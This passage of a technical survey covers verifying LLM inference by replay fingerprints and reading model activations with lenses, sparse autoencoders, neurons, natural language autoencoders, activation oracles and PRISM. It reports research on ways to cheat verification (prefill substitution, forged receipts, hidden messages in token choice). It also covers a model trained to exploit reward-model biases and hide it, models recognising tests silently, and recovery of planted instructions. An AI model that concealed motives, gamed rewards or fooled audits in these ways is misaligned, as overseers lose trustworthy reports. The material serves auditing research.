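The results are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a random faulty sample scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. That figure includes thresholds at which the test would reject many honest runs. When only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent were counted, the AUC was 0.9854 from two tokens and 1.0000 from four. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce 100 false alarms for every 10,000 honest replies.

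Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to pass an AUC of 0.999 on the same fault. For the 8-bit cache, it reached an AUC of 0.998 with 3,000 tokens, while Activation-DiFR needed only eight to reach the same AUC. Thousands of tokens usually come from many replies, so Token-DiFR can show that a server was misconfigured during a given week but not much about one short reply, which an activation fingerprint can test individually.

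How much an operator must store depends heavily on whether the two sides use the same hardware. The table gives the storage needed to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of at least 0.999, again with false positives limited to 1 per cent:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
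| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Moving the provider to an A100 made the Activation-DiFR fingerprint about 26 times as large, but it still takes only 7.25 bytes per token. An operator who doesn't know what hardware a future verifier will have can therefore store the larger fingerprint.

Mismatched hardware hardly affected Token-DiFR on the two 8-billion-parameter models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 99.9 per cent of tokens matched when both sides used the reference setup, but only about 95 per cent matched when the provider used Hugging Face's software. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the software was responsible. The Hugging Face gaps were at least as large as those from the 8-bit cache, so the researchers left these runs out of the main honest group. When they included those runs, the 8-bit cache became hard to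 detect, but 4-bit weights and wrong seeds were still easy to detect.

The definition of an honest run is therefore partly a choice, and a threshold set on one group of machines may not suit another. Differences between systems are also partly systematic. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that numerical deviations carry enough information to identify the inference system from its text replies alone. An investigation would best calibrate its threshold by replaying known honest runs from the original type of hardware on the machine that will do the tracing.

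### When a replay fails the test

A failed test shows that the two runs differed, but not why. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's Token-DiFR score was consistent with its claim of near-16-bit precision, and Silicon Flow's was consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

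A failed replay can therefore come from a few missing words in the record, so an investigator should check the system prompt and the exact token numbers before suspecting the model. A failure also doesn't show bad intent. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* examines an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after compression to 4 bits. On all three base models tested, Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit models as adversarial too, because its score measures distance from a full-precision reference and both kinds of model are far from it.

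Other methods do not need a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that auditors who accept approximate matches leave room for cheating, such as hiding messages in the choice of tokens. It finds that ordinary serving software can reproduce results exactly if the provider records the right information, though the results still vary with the conditions of the run.

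All the replay methods require the verifier to have the model's weights, so the company that owns a closed model can run these checks but its customers can't. A verifier can check a cryptographic proof without the weights, but proofs are still very slow to produce. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run on Llama-2-70B in which the prover took about 13.9 hours for a single inference, even though it proved only five of 163 chunks of the computation. Checking the proof took 46.3 seconds on an ordinary processor.

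### A match does not show that the model wrote the text

The hand-written "Rome" from the earlier example would pass both activation checks. Karvonen and colleagues describe an activation fingerprint as proof of reconstructability, meaning that some run of the model on this text produces these states. Authenticity of generation is a stronger property that requires the text to have come from the model's own sampling.

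Ong and colleagues describe a cheaper way to exploit the gap. A provider could let a small model write the reply, run the reply through the large model in one prefill pass, and take the fingerprints from that pass. Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still discourage cheating, because the provider has to run the correct model anyway. But they put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decoding, and the LLM-42 estimate was higher, so a dishonest provider could save a good deal of money.

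Someone could replace a sentence in a logged reply and recompute the fingerprints. An investigator could then trace the new sentence through the model and give a detailed, convincing explanation of why the model assigned each word a high probability, even though the model never wrote the sentence.

Token-DiFR offers some protection, because text from another source usually won't match what the model would sample with the given seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed only 100 tokens to detect that the correct model had run with the wrong seed, with an AUC of 0.9999. Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting the same fault when false positives were limited to 1 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where a check has to be as reliable as possible. The user should choose the seed, because a provider that chose it afterwards could try many seeds until one fit the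 text. At temperature zero no seed is needed, and the verifier only has to check that each token had the highest logit, allowing for near-ties.

With either method, a matching fingerprint shows only that the investigator is examining the right states for this text. Explaining the output still requires reading and testing those states.

### A signal of the internal path in the text

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, asks whether the wording of a text can carry evidence of which internal state a model used, even when two different states lead to the same answer. He uses tiny models that he designed so that the relevant states are known in advance.

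The task takes four numbers from 0 to 15 and uses modular arithmetic, in which "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16:

$$z_1 = (a+b) \bmod 16, \quad z_2 = (z_1+c) \bmod 16, \quad z_3 = (5z_2+d) \bmod 16, \quad y = z_3 \bmod 8.$$

One part of the model computes $z_2$. The next part receives only $z_2$ and $d$ and computes $z_3$. The last part receives only $z_3$ and computes the answer $y$, so $z_2$ and $d$ can affect $y$ only through $z_3$.

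For the prompt $(1,1,2,1)$, $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is 4. Then $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$, so $z_3$ and the answer are both 5. Belay runs the prompt again but replaces $z_2$ with 12. This gives $5 \times 12 + 1 = 61$, so $z_3$ is 13, but the answer is still 5. Adding 8 to $z_2$ leaves the answer unchanged for every prompt, because it adds 40 to $5z_2$. That raises $z_3$ by 8 modulo 16, and the final step removes the difference.

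He built one version as a simple feed-forward network with 12,648 parameters and another from two small transformers with 546,088 parameters in total. He trained both to produce the correct $z_2$ and $z_3$ as well as the answer. To test whether later steps used $z_2$, he replaced it with values that should change the answer, values that should not, and its original value. Five feed-forward models and three transformers each passed all 28,672 test cases.

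During a run, software attached to the model records $z_2$ and $z_3$ in receipts. Each receipt carries a short code computed from its contents and a secret key, so a verifier with the same key can detect changes. After the verifier accepts the receipts, the value of $z_2$ influences the wording of a short report on the calculation. The report has 24 places where the generator chooses among eight interchangeable words, and each value of $z_2$ makes four of the eight slightly more likely. For $z_2 = 4$, one sentence might be "Here the calculation explicitly shows that answer is 5 therefore", and for $z_2 = 12$, it might be "Now the derivation precisely reports namely answer is 5 thus". The two runs use the same random numbers, so any difference in wording comes from the value of $z_2$.

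A detector combines eight reports from each run and scores them against the patterns for all 16 possible states. Belay set the detector's threshold at the highest score among 512 calibration cases without a signal. A new case of the same kind therefore has at most a 1 in 513 chance of triggering a false detection.

Each of the two designs passed on all 128 pairs in a public test and on another 128 that Belay had sealed before training. A design passed on a pair only if both runs followed the expected path, their receipts verified, and the detector identified both states correctly.

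The result depends on trusting the recording software, the verifier and the secret key. Anyone who controlled the recorder could issue a receipt for a state that never occurred, and the wording would carry that false state as reliably as a real one. Because checking a receipt requires the same key as making one, an outside auditor who could check receipts could also forge them. Belay did not test edited or paraphrased text, and he notes that a separately stored receipt is simpler and stronger evidence than the wording. The signal in the wording is mainly useful if the text has been separated from its records.

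Finding a state to certify is harder in a model that was not designed around one. Belay trained three more small transformers on the answer alone, and all three answered every test question correctly. In one of them, he trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from an activation, at 20 combinations of layer and token position. The best probe identified $z_2$ correctly 23.80 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent by chance and a target of 70 per cent. For $z_2 \bmod 8$, the best result was 45.54 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. For distinguishing $z_2$ from $z_2 + 8$, it was 50.39 per cent, which is about chance. None of the 20 sites met the criteria, so he did not run causal tests or add a signal.

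Belay suggests that the information may be spread across positions or stored in a form that linear probes can't read. The task may also explain part of the failure. The answer depends only on $z_2 \bmod 8$, so training on answers alone doesn't require the model to distinguish 4 from 12. A probe that perfectly recovered only $z_2 \bmod 8$ would identify the full $z_2$ half the time, short of the 70 per cent target. The model may not compute $z_2$ as a separate step, since it can add multiples of all four inputs and take the remainder once.

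## Translating activations into readable states

Belay could train probes for $z_2$ because he had designed the task and knew what to look for. An investigator who replays a real conversation usually has a vector of several thousand numbers and no list of variables to probe for. Several methods turn the vector into something a person can read. Lenses produce a ranked list of words, sparse autoencoders produce a set of labelled features, and the newest methods produce whole sentences. Sentences can express far more than a word list, but they leave more room for invented details.

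### Lenses

The logit lens, which ranked "France" first in the earlier Eiffel Tower prompt, normalises the residual stream $h_\ell$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The lens needs no training and very little computation, so it makes a good first check.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 20 as at the last layer. This assumption often fails in early layers, and the top tokens look random even when the state contains a lot of information.

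Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change between layers with the Jacobian lens. A small change to $h_\ell$ at position $t$ alters the final-layer state at that position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes this effect. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, and then apply the unembedding step:

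$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to mention a concept and how it uses the concept in that text. Averaging mostly keeps the general tendency. A high-scoring word is therefore one that the state tends to make the model say at some point, though not necessarily next.

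Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply," and the model only counted to five. As it counted, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly in the intermediate layers, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" appeared in the prompt or the reply. The top-ranked words were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switched to the predicted next token.

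Because the lens gives a direction for each token, researchers can also use it to edit a state. They measure how far the activation extends along two of these directions, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Exchanging "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from eight to six, the number of legs an ant has, so the model must have been using the information that the lens labelled "spider".

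The basic Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the lens has no entry for the building. Most of the model's features also lie outside the states that the lens identifies. Anthropic reports that when its researchers kept Claude from using these states, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Recalling simple facts does not depend on these states either, so the lens might show little in a trace of "Rome" even though the model retrieved the city internally. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so investigators outside Anthropic can try it.

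### Splitting an activation into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can pick up properties that have no single-word name. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The basic design has two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

The encoder compares the activation $h$ with many directions, usually far more than $h$ has dimensions, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$ by adding the directions of the active features. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most feature strengths $f_i$ to zero.

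In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, suppose the directions stand for "landmark", "Italian" and "legal text", "landmark" points along $(1, 0)$, and the biases are zero. For the activation $(2, 0.1)$, the three comparisons give 2, −0.91 and −1.09, so only "landmark" is active. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$, so the reading omits the remainder, $(0, 0.1)$.

If "landmark" and "Italian" are both present with strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$. Each feature's measured strength is only 0.5, because the two directions partly cancel. In thousands of dimensions, the directions are closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less, but they still interfere somewhat.

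After training, an autoencoder's features are numbered but not labelled. A typical labelling pipeline collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes automated labelling for Llama-3-8B and reports that training the autoencoder on chat conversations produced the most effective features for chat applications.

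Some labels are too vague to help much. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, feature 39119 at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B has the label "clean and prepared processing", written by one of Google's small Gemini models. An investigator who found this feature in a trace would still have to read the passages that activate it to learn what it responds to. Clear labels can also mislead. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly is especially doubtful when the feature is only weakly active.

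The autoencoder can also go wrong. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Another fault is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. A "city" feature might be inactive on "Rome" because a separate "Rome" feature activates instead. Someone reading the list of active features could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Rome as a city.

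High average scores do not rule out these problems. Autoencoders can produce features with plausible labels even from untrained transformers with random weights. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. If an investigator can define the property in advance, a linear probe is usually the better choice. Sparse features are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to specify, and for dividing a state into parts that an investigator can switch off one by one. Transcoders extend this approach by replacing a whole MLP layer with sparse features.

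### The dispute over neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the older view.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata says the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both. He also reports that almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data.

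In the remaining pattern, which he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B separately, as two "poles". In preliminary figures, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones; about 7 per cent have two related jobs; and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

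Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so the larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

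Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to the loose definition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that labeling individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects that fires together with a neuron for socks might be part of a plan to take over the world.

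*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to the essay, argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. In one test, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons available at each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction loss rose by just 2.9 per cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even 320 neurons per layer would come to 9,600 per token in a model with 30 layers. Every one of them could have a clear label and the explanation would still be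 far too long to read.

Tracing one output only requires knowing what a neuron contributed in that run. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label, which describes only the texts that activate it, does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. That result supports using neurons in traces of single outputs, even if Nanda is right that many of them lack one meaning across all texts.

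### Natural language autoencoders

An investigator who uses features or neurons still has to interpret a list of them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train two language models, one to translate an activation into text and the other to translate the text back into an activation.

The first model, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. Software inserts the activation into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second model, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the text without the activation and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to the original $h$. The score is the fraction of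 variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an intermediate activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. Training both models on these descriptions gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on the descriptions may have passed on some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about how language models work, and the researchers did not study those biases carefully.

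They tested the descriptions on five tasks in which they could predict what information the activation should contain. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models, though not always by much. On a classification task, the score for the Claude Opus 4.6 version rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that training improves the descriptions, but not that the method beats reading the prompt.

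The two models could have developed a private code, with meaning hidden in the choice or order of words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions invent details. For a prompt that asked for a rhyming couplet, they referred to a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The rate of false statements was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting true statements harmed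 the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a couplet about a carrot that Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed with "rabbit". They took the description of the model's state at the line break before the second line and changed the rabbit references to mouse references. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's state. This worked about half the time, giving endings such as "mouse" or "house". Replacing the state outright with the reconstructed vector had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The description had captured something that influenced the rhyme, but the reconstruction was not an adequate substitute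 for the state in Opus 4.6.

The descriptions also miss things. The researchers checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens in each transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They found such signs in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the descriptions revealed this recognition less often than the model's written reasoning did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark about being tested didn't mention it. So if a topic is missing from the descriptions, that is only weak evidence that it was missing from the computation.

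Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of those biases and hide this. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The results also depended on the layer. When a natural language autoencoder was applied two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

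The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained information about the fictional study. If it mentions the study, the idea may have come from the activation or from those weights. The mention is useful in either case to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it helps explain a particular recipe only if it came from the activation.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every state at one layer in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Investigators have to choose which parts to read, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

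### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the model under study, that answers questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" The user's question follows placeholder tokens in the prompt, and software adds the activations to the oracle's residual stream at those tokens. In the original method, developers train the oracle to answer questions about hidden system prompts, do yes-or-no classification, and predict the text before or after a token.

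The developers tested oracles on models with secrets or harmful tendencies. One model had learned to give hints about a word without saying it, and the user could ask the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, even though their training included no activations from the altered models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Their training set was small and narrow, which probably made these errors worse.

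A question can also suggest its own answer. If an investigator asks whether the model represented a user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because this is a plausible guess. An unprompted mention of Russian in a natural language autoencoder's output is stronger evidence. An oracle is therefore most useful for following up a specific hypothesis, ideally with several wordings of the question and with control activations for which the answer should be no.

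### PRISM

Agents often work under many instructions at once, and a single description or answer tends to cover only the main one. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a model to list all of them. PRISM takes the layer-16 activations from the last 128 tokens of a reply by Qwen3.5-9B, without the prompt, and produces a bullet list of instructions. It reuses the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and adds a small set of weights and a trained step that converts the activations into inputs.

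PRISM first learns the format through supervised training on about 280,000 examples. In a second stage, another language model judges the lists. Coverage is the share of true instructions that the list contains, and the hallucination rate is the share of listed items without support. The reward is coverage minus 0.4 times the hallucination rate, with a further penalty for lists that are much too long or too short. For example, a request for a polite email to the user's boss that mentions a date and does not reveal a surprise party contains four instructions. A list with three of them and one unsupported item has a coverage of 0.75, a hallucination rate of 0.25 and a reward of 0.65.

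Gressel and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts, half of which contained a hidden objective or an instruction planted in a document, web page or similar source. They compared PRISM with activation oracles, with an earlier question-answering method called LatentQA, and with GPT-5.5, which received the reply but no activations.

| Method | Instructions recovered | Unsupported items | Hidden or planted instructions recovered |
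|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 76.7% | 2.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.5, reply only | 59.0% | 0.0% | 54.6% |
| Activation oracles | 53.6% | 0.6% | 44.8% |
| LatentQA | 44.2% | 2.1% | 35.6% |

The activation oracles' output contained less invented content than PRISM's, largely because they gave one broad summary, which leaves little room for error. Neither they nor LatentQA were designed to produce complete lists, so the comparison favours PRISM. GPT-5.5 recovered more than either from the reply alone, although it lost many points for the length of its lists. Any method that reads activations should therefore be compared with a good model that reads only the text.

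PRISM relies partly on the reply. The researchers kept each reply fixed but recomputed its activations with attention to the prompt blocked. PRISM still recovered 53.8 per cent of the instructions, and 93 per cent on simple, harmless requests. For example, a polite email suggests that someone asked for politeness. The scoring cannot fully separate such guesses from information in the activations, because the judge accepts any item that the prompt or reply supports.

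### Accurate reconstruction and false descriptions

A natural language autoencoder with a high FVE can still give a false description. If the verbaliser copied the prompt, the reconstructor could run the copy through the same layers and recover the state almost exactly, but the investigator would learn nothing about what the model had computed from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find descriptions that quote the prompt, although the 500-token limit prevents complete copies of longer prompts.

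False details can also survive because the reconstructor only has to produce a vector close to the original. Naming the wrong king of the right dynasty may bring the vector closer than naming no king, so training can reward the error. In the researchers' deletion test, removing a false but related statement harmed the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, which is consistent with this explanation.

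The score also measures how much of the activation's variance the description captures, regardless of how that part affects the output. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could include the part that made the model choose "Rome" over "Paris". Anthropic reports that the states identified by the Jacobian lens have a causal effect on complex tasks even though they are smaller than other parts of the activation. The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct could also include what determined the output.

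A true description may not match anything the model worked out. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a state almost surely determines the whole prompt, so a powerful enough reader could infer anything from the state that it could infer from the text. For example, a verbaliser might combine a user's spelling, time zone and favourite sport and conclude that the user is Irish, even if the model under study never combined those clues. Simpler methods such as linear probes have less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their verbaliser is also limited because it receives only one activation, but they have not shown that this prevents the problem.

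Even if the model did represent a fact, it may not have acted on it. Gressel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B 1,500 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, and the model did not comply with any of them, yet PRISM still recovered 61.5 per cent of the adversarial instructions. An investigator who found "write malware" among the recovered instructions would be wrong to conclude that the model was following it, even though the instruction was present in the model's state. Determining whether the model acted on what it represented requires an intervention, such as the exchange of "spider" and "ant".

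### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with the least resource-intensive method that can answer the question, and to check any important result with a method that makes different kinds of errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between their descriptions and sparse features, though the descriptions were often more specific than the features could support.

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
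|---|---|---|
| Which next word does this layer favour? | Logit lens | Meaningless lists in early layers |
| Which concepts might this state lead the model to mention, now or later? | Jacobian lens | Misses concepts without a single-token name and much routine processing |
| Does the state contain a property that can be defined in advance? | Linear probe | The property may be present but unused |
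| Which separate parts make up the state? | Sparse features or neurons | Vague labels, and for sparse features an unexplained remainder |
| What might be going on, when there is no hypothesis yet? | Natural language autoencoder | Invented details and high cost |
| Does the state support one specific hypothesis? | Activation oracle | The question can suggest the answer |
| Which instructions had the model received? | PRISM | Includes instructions that the model refused or ignored |

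## Following states from step to step

A single reading describes one activation, so to explain how a model got from a question to an answer, an investigator has to put readings in order and work out how one state led to the next. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a June 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives an example from Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, which answered "How many diagonals does a convex octagon have?" with "20", without writing any working. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder to describe the state at the last token before the answer, one layer at a time. The general formula, $n(n-3)/2$, appeared in the descriptions from layer 38 onwards, and the number 20 from layer 39.

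The model appears to have recalled the formula and applied it, but it may have memorised the answer and also recalled the formula without using it.

### Layers and positions

Readings can run across layers or across token positions. The octagon sequence runs across layers at one token position and shows a single prediction taking shape. Readings across token positions, usually at a fixed layer, can show a topic or plan developing over a reply. Steps between these positions can be longer than one token. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses the final-layer state at each sentence boundary.

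The model's wiring differs along the two axes. Writing $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$,

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}).$$

The layer-20 state at a token feeds directly into the layer-21 state at the same token, but it is not an input to the layer-20 state at the next token. It can affect that next state only by changing which token the model outputs, so it has no effect on it within a prompt, where the text is already fixed. Successive readings at one layer can therefore look like a causal chain even though none of them directly affects the next.

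The spacing of the readings also affects what they reveal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) averaged activations over windows of tokens before describing them, so that a long transcript needed fewer descriptions. When a model was hiding a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of its reply, so the word dropped out when the windows were wider. When a model had invented a record because a tool was broken, signs of the invention were about equally common throughout the invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it.

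### Building a transition table

A state abstraction is a rule that maps each activation to one of a few labelled states. A common way to make one is k-means clustering, which places $k$ centres among the activations, then repeatedly assigns each activation to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. Someone then reads the text that produced the activations in each group and names the group.

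Suppose a model is adding up a shopping bill, and an investigator labels each step as recalling a price, calculating, or writing a result. The investigator counts how often each state follows each other state in 300 transitions (the numbers are invented):

| Current state | Next: recalling | Next: calculating | Next: writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Calculating | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
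| Writing | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the estimated transition probabilities,

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$. The estimated probability of calculating after recalling is 0.5. The zero in the middle row would make any later move from calculating to calculating impossible, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count.

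### Testing whether the current state is enough

The table assumes that the process is Markov, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To test this, the investigator predicts the next state in new runs, first from the current state alone and then from the current and previous states. The score is the average of $-\ln p$ in nats, where $p is the predicted probability of the state that followed. Lower scores are better.

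In the example, the table gives even odds of recalling or writing after calculating, so the average loss there is 0.69 nats. Suppose the model reached "calculating" from "recalling" 50 times and went on to "writing" in 45 of them, and reached it from "writing" another 50 times and went back to "recalling" in 45. If new runs follow the same pattern, knowing the previous state cuts the loss to 0.33 nats. The investigator could keep the longer history or split "calculating" into two states. Comparing the larger table with the original requires new runs, because the larger table always fits the data it was built from at least as well as the original does. With five states, adding the previous state raises the number of probabilities from 25 to 125.

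An earlier state may add information even when the previous one doesn't, because attention lets the model look up a price from 500 tokens ago without carrying it through the states in between. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), transformers therefore have no inherent incentive to compress the past into states with consistent transition rules. To address this, the paper adds a training objective that teaches the model to predict its own next internal state.

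*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) shows the difference with a counting task. A network receives a number of tokens followed by a trigger, and has to output the same number of response tokens. Recurrent networks, which pass a single state from step to step, kept a running count that went up before the trigger and down after it. Two-layer transformers without position information recomputed the total at every step, in effect counting each token before the trigger as +1 and each response as −1. An investigator looking for a running count in those transformers would be looking for something they didn't use.

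Extra history can also influence a model when it shouldn't. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), the model has to recognise dead ends in a search. Whether a position is a dead end depends only on that position, but an ordinary transformer's prediction depends on the whole path that led there. Blocking attention to earlier positions in the search removes this dependence.

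Another approach is to define states by what follows them. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) merges histories that lead to nearly the same distribution of future outputs, so the merged state is sufficient by construction, up to the chosen tolerance. These distributions are hard to estimate for real text because few histories recur.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

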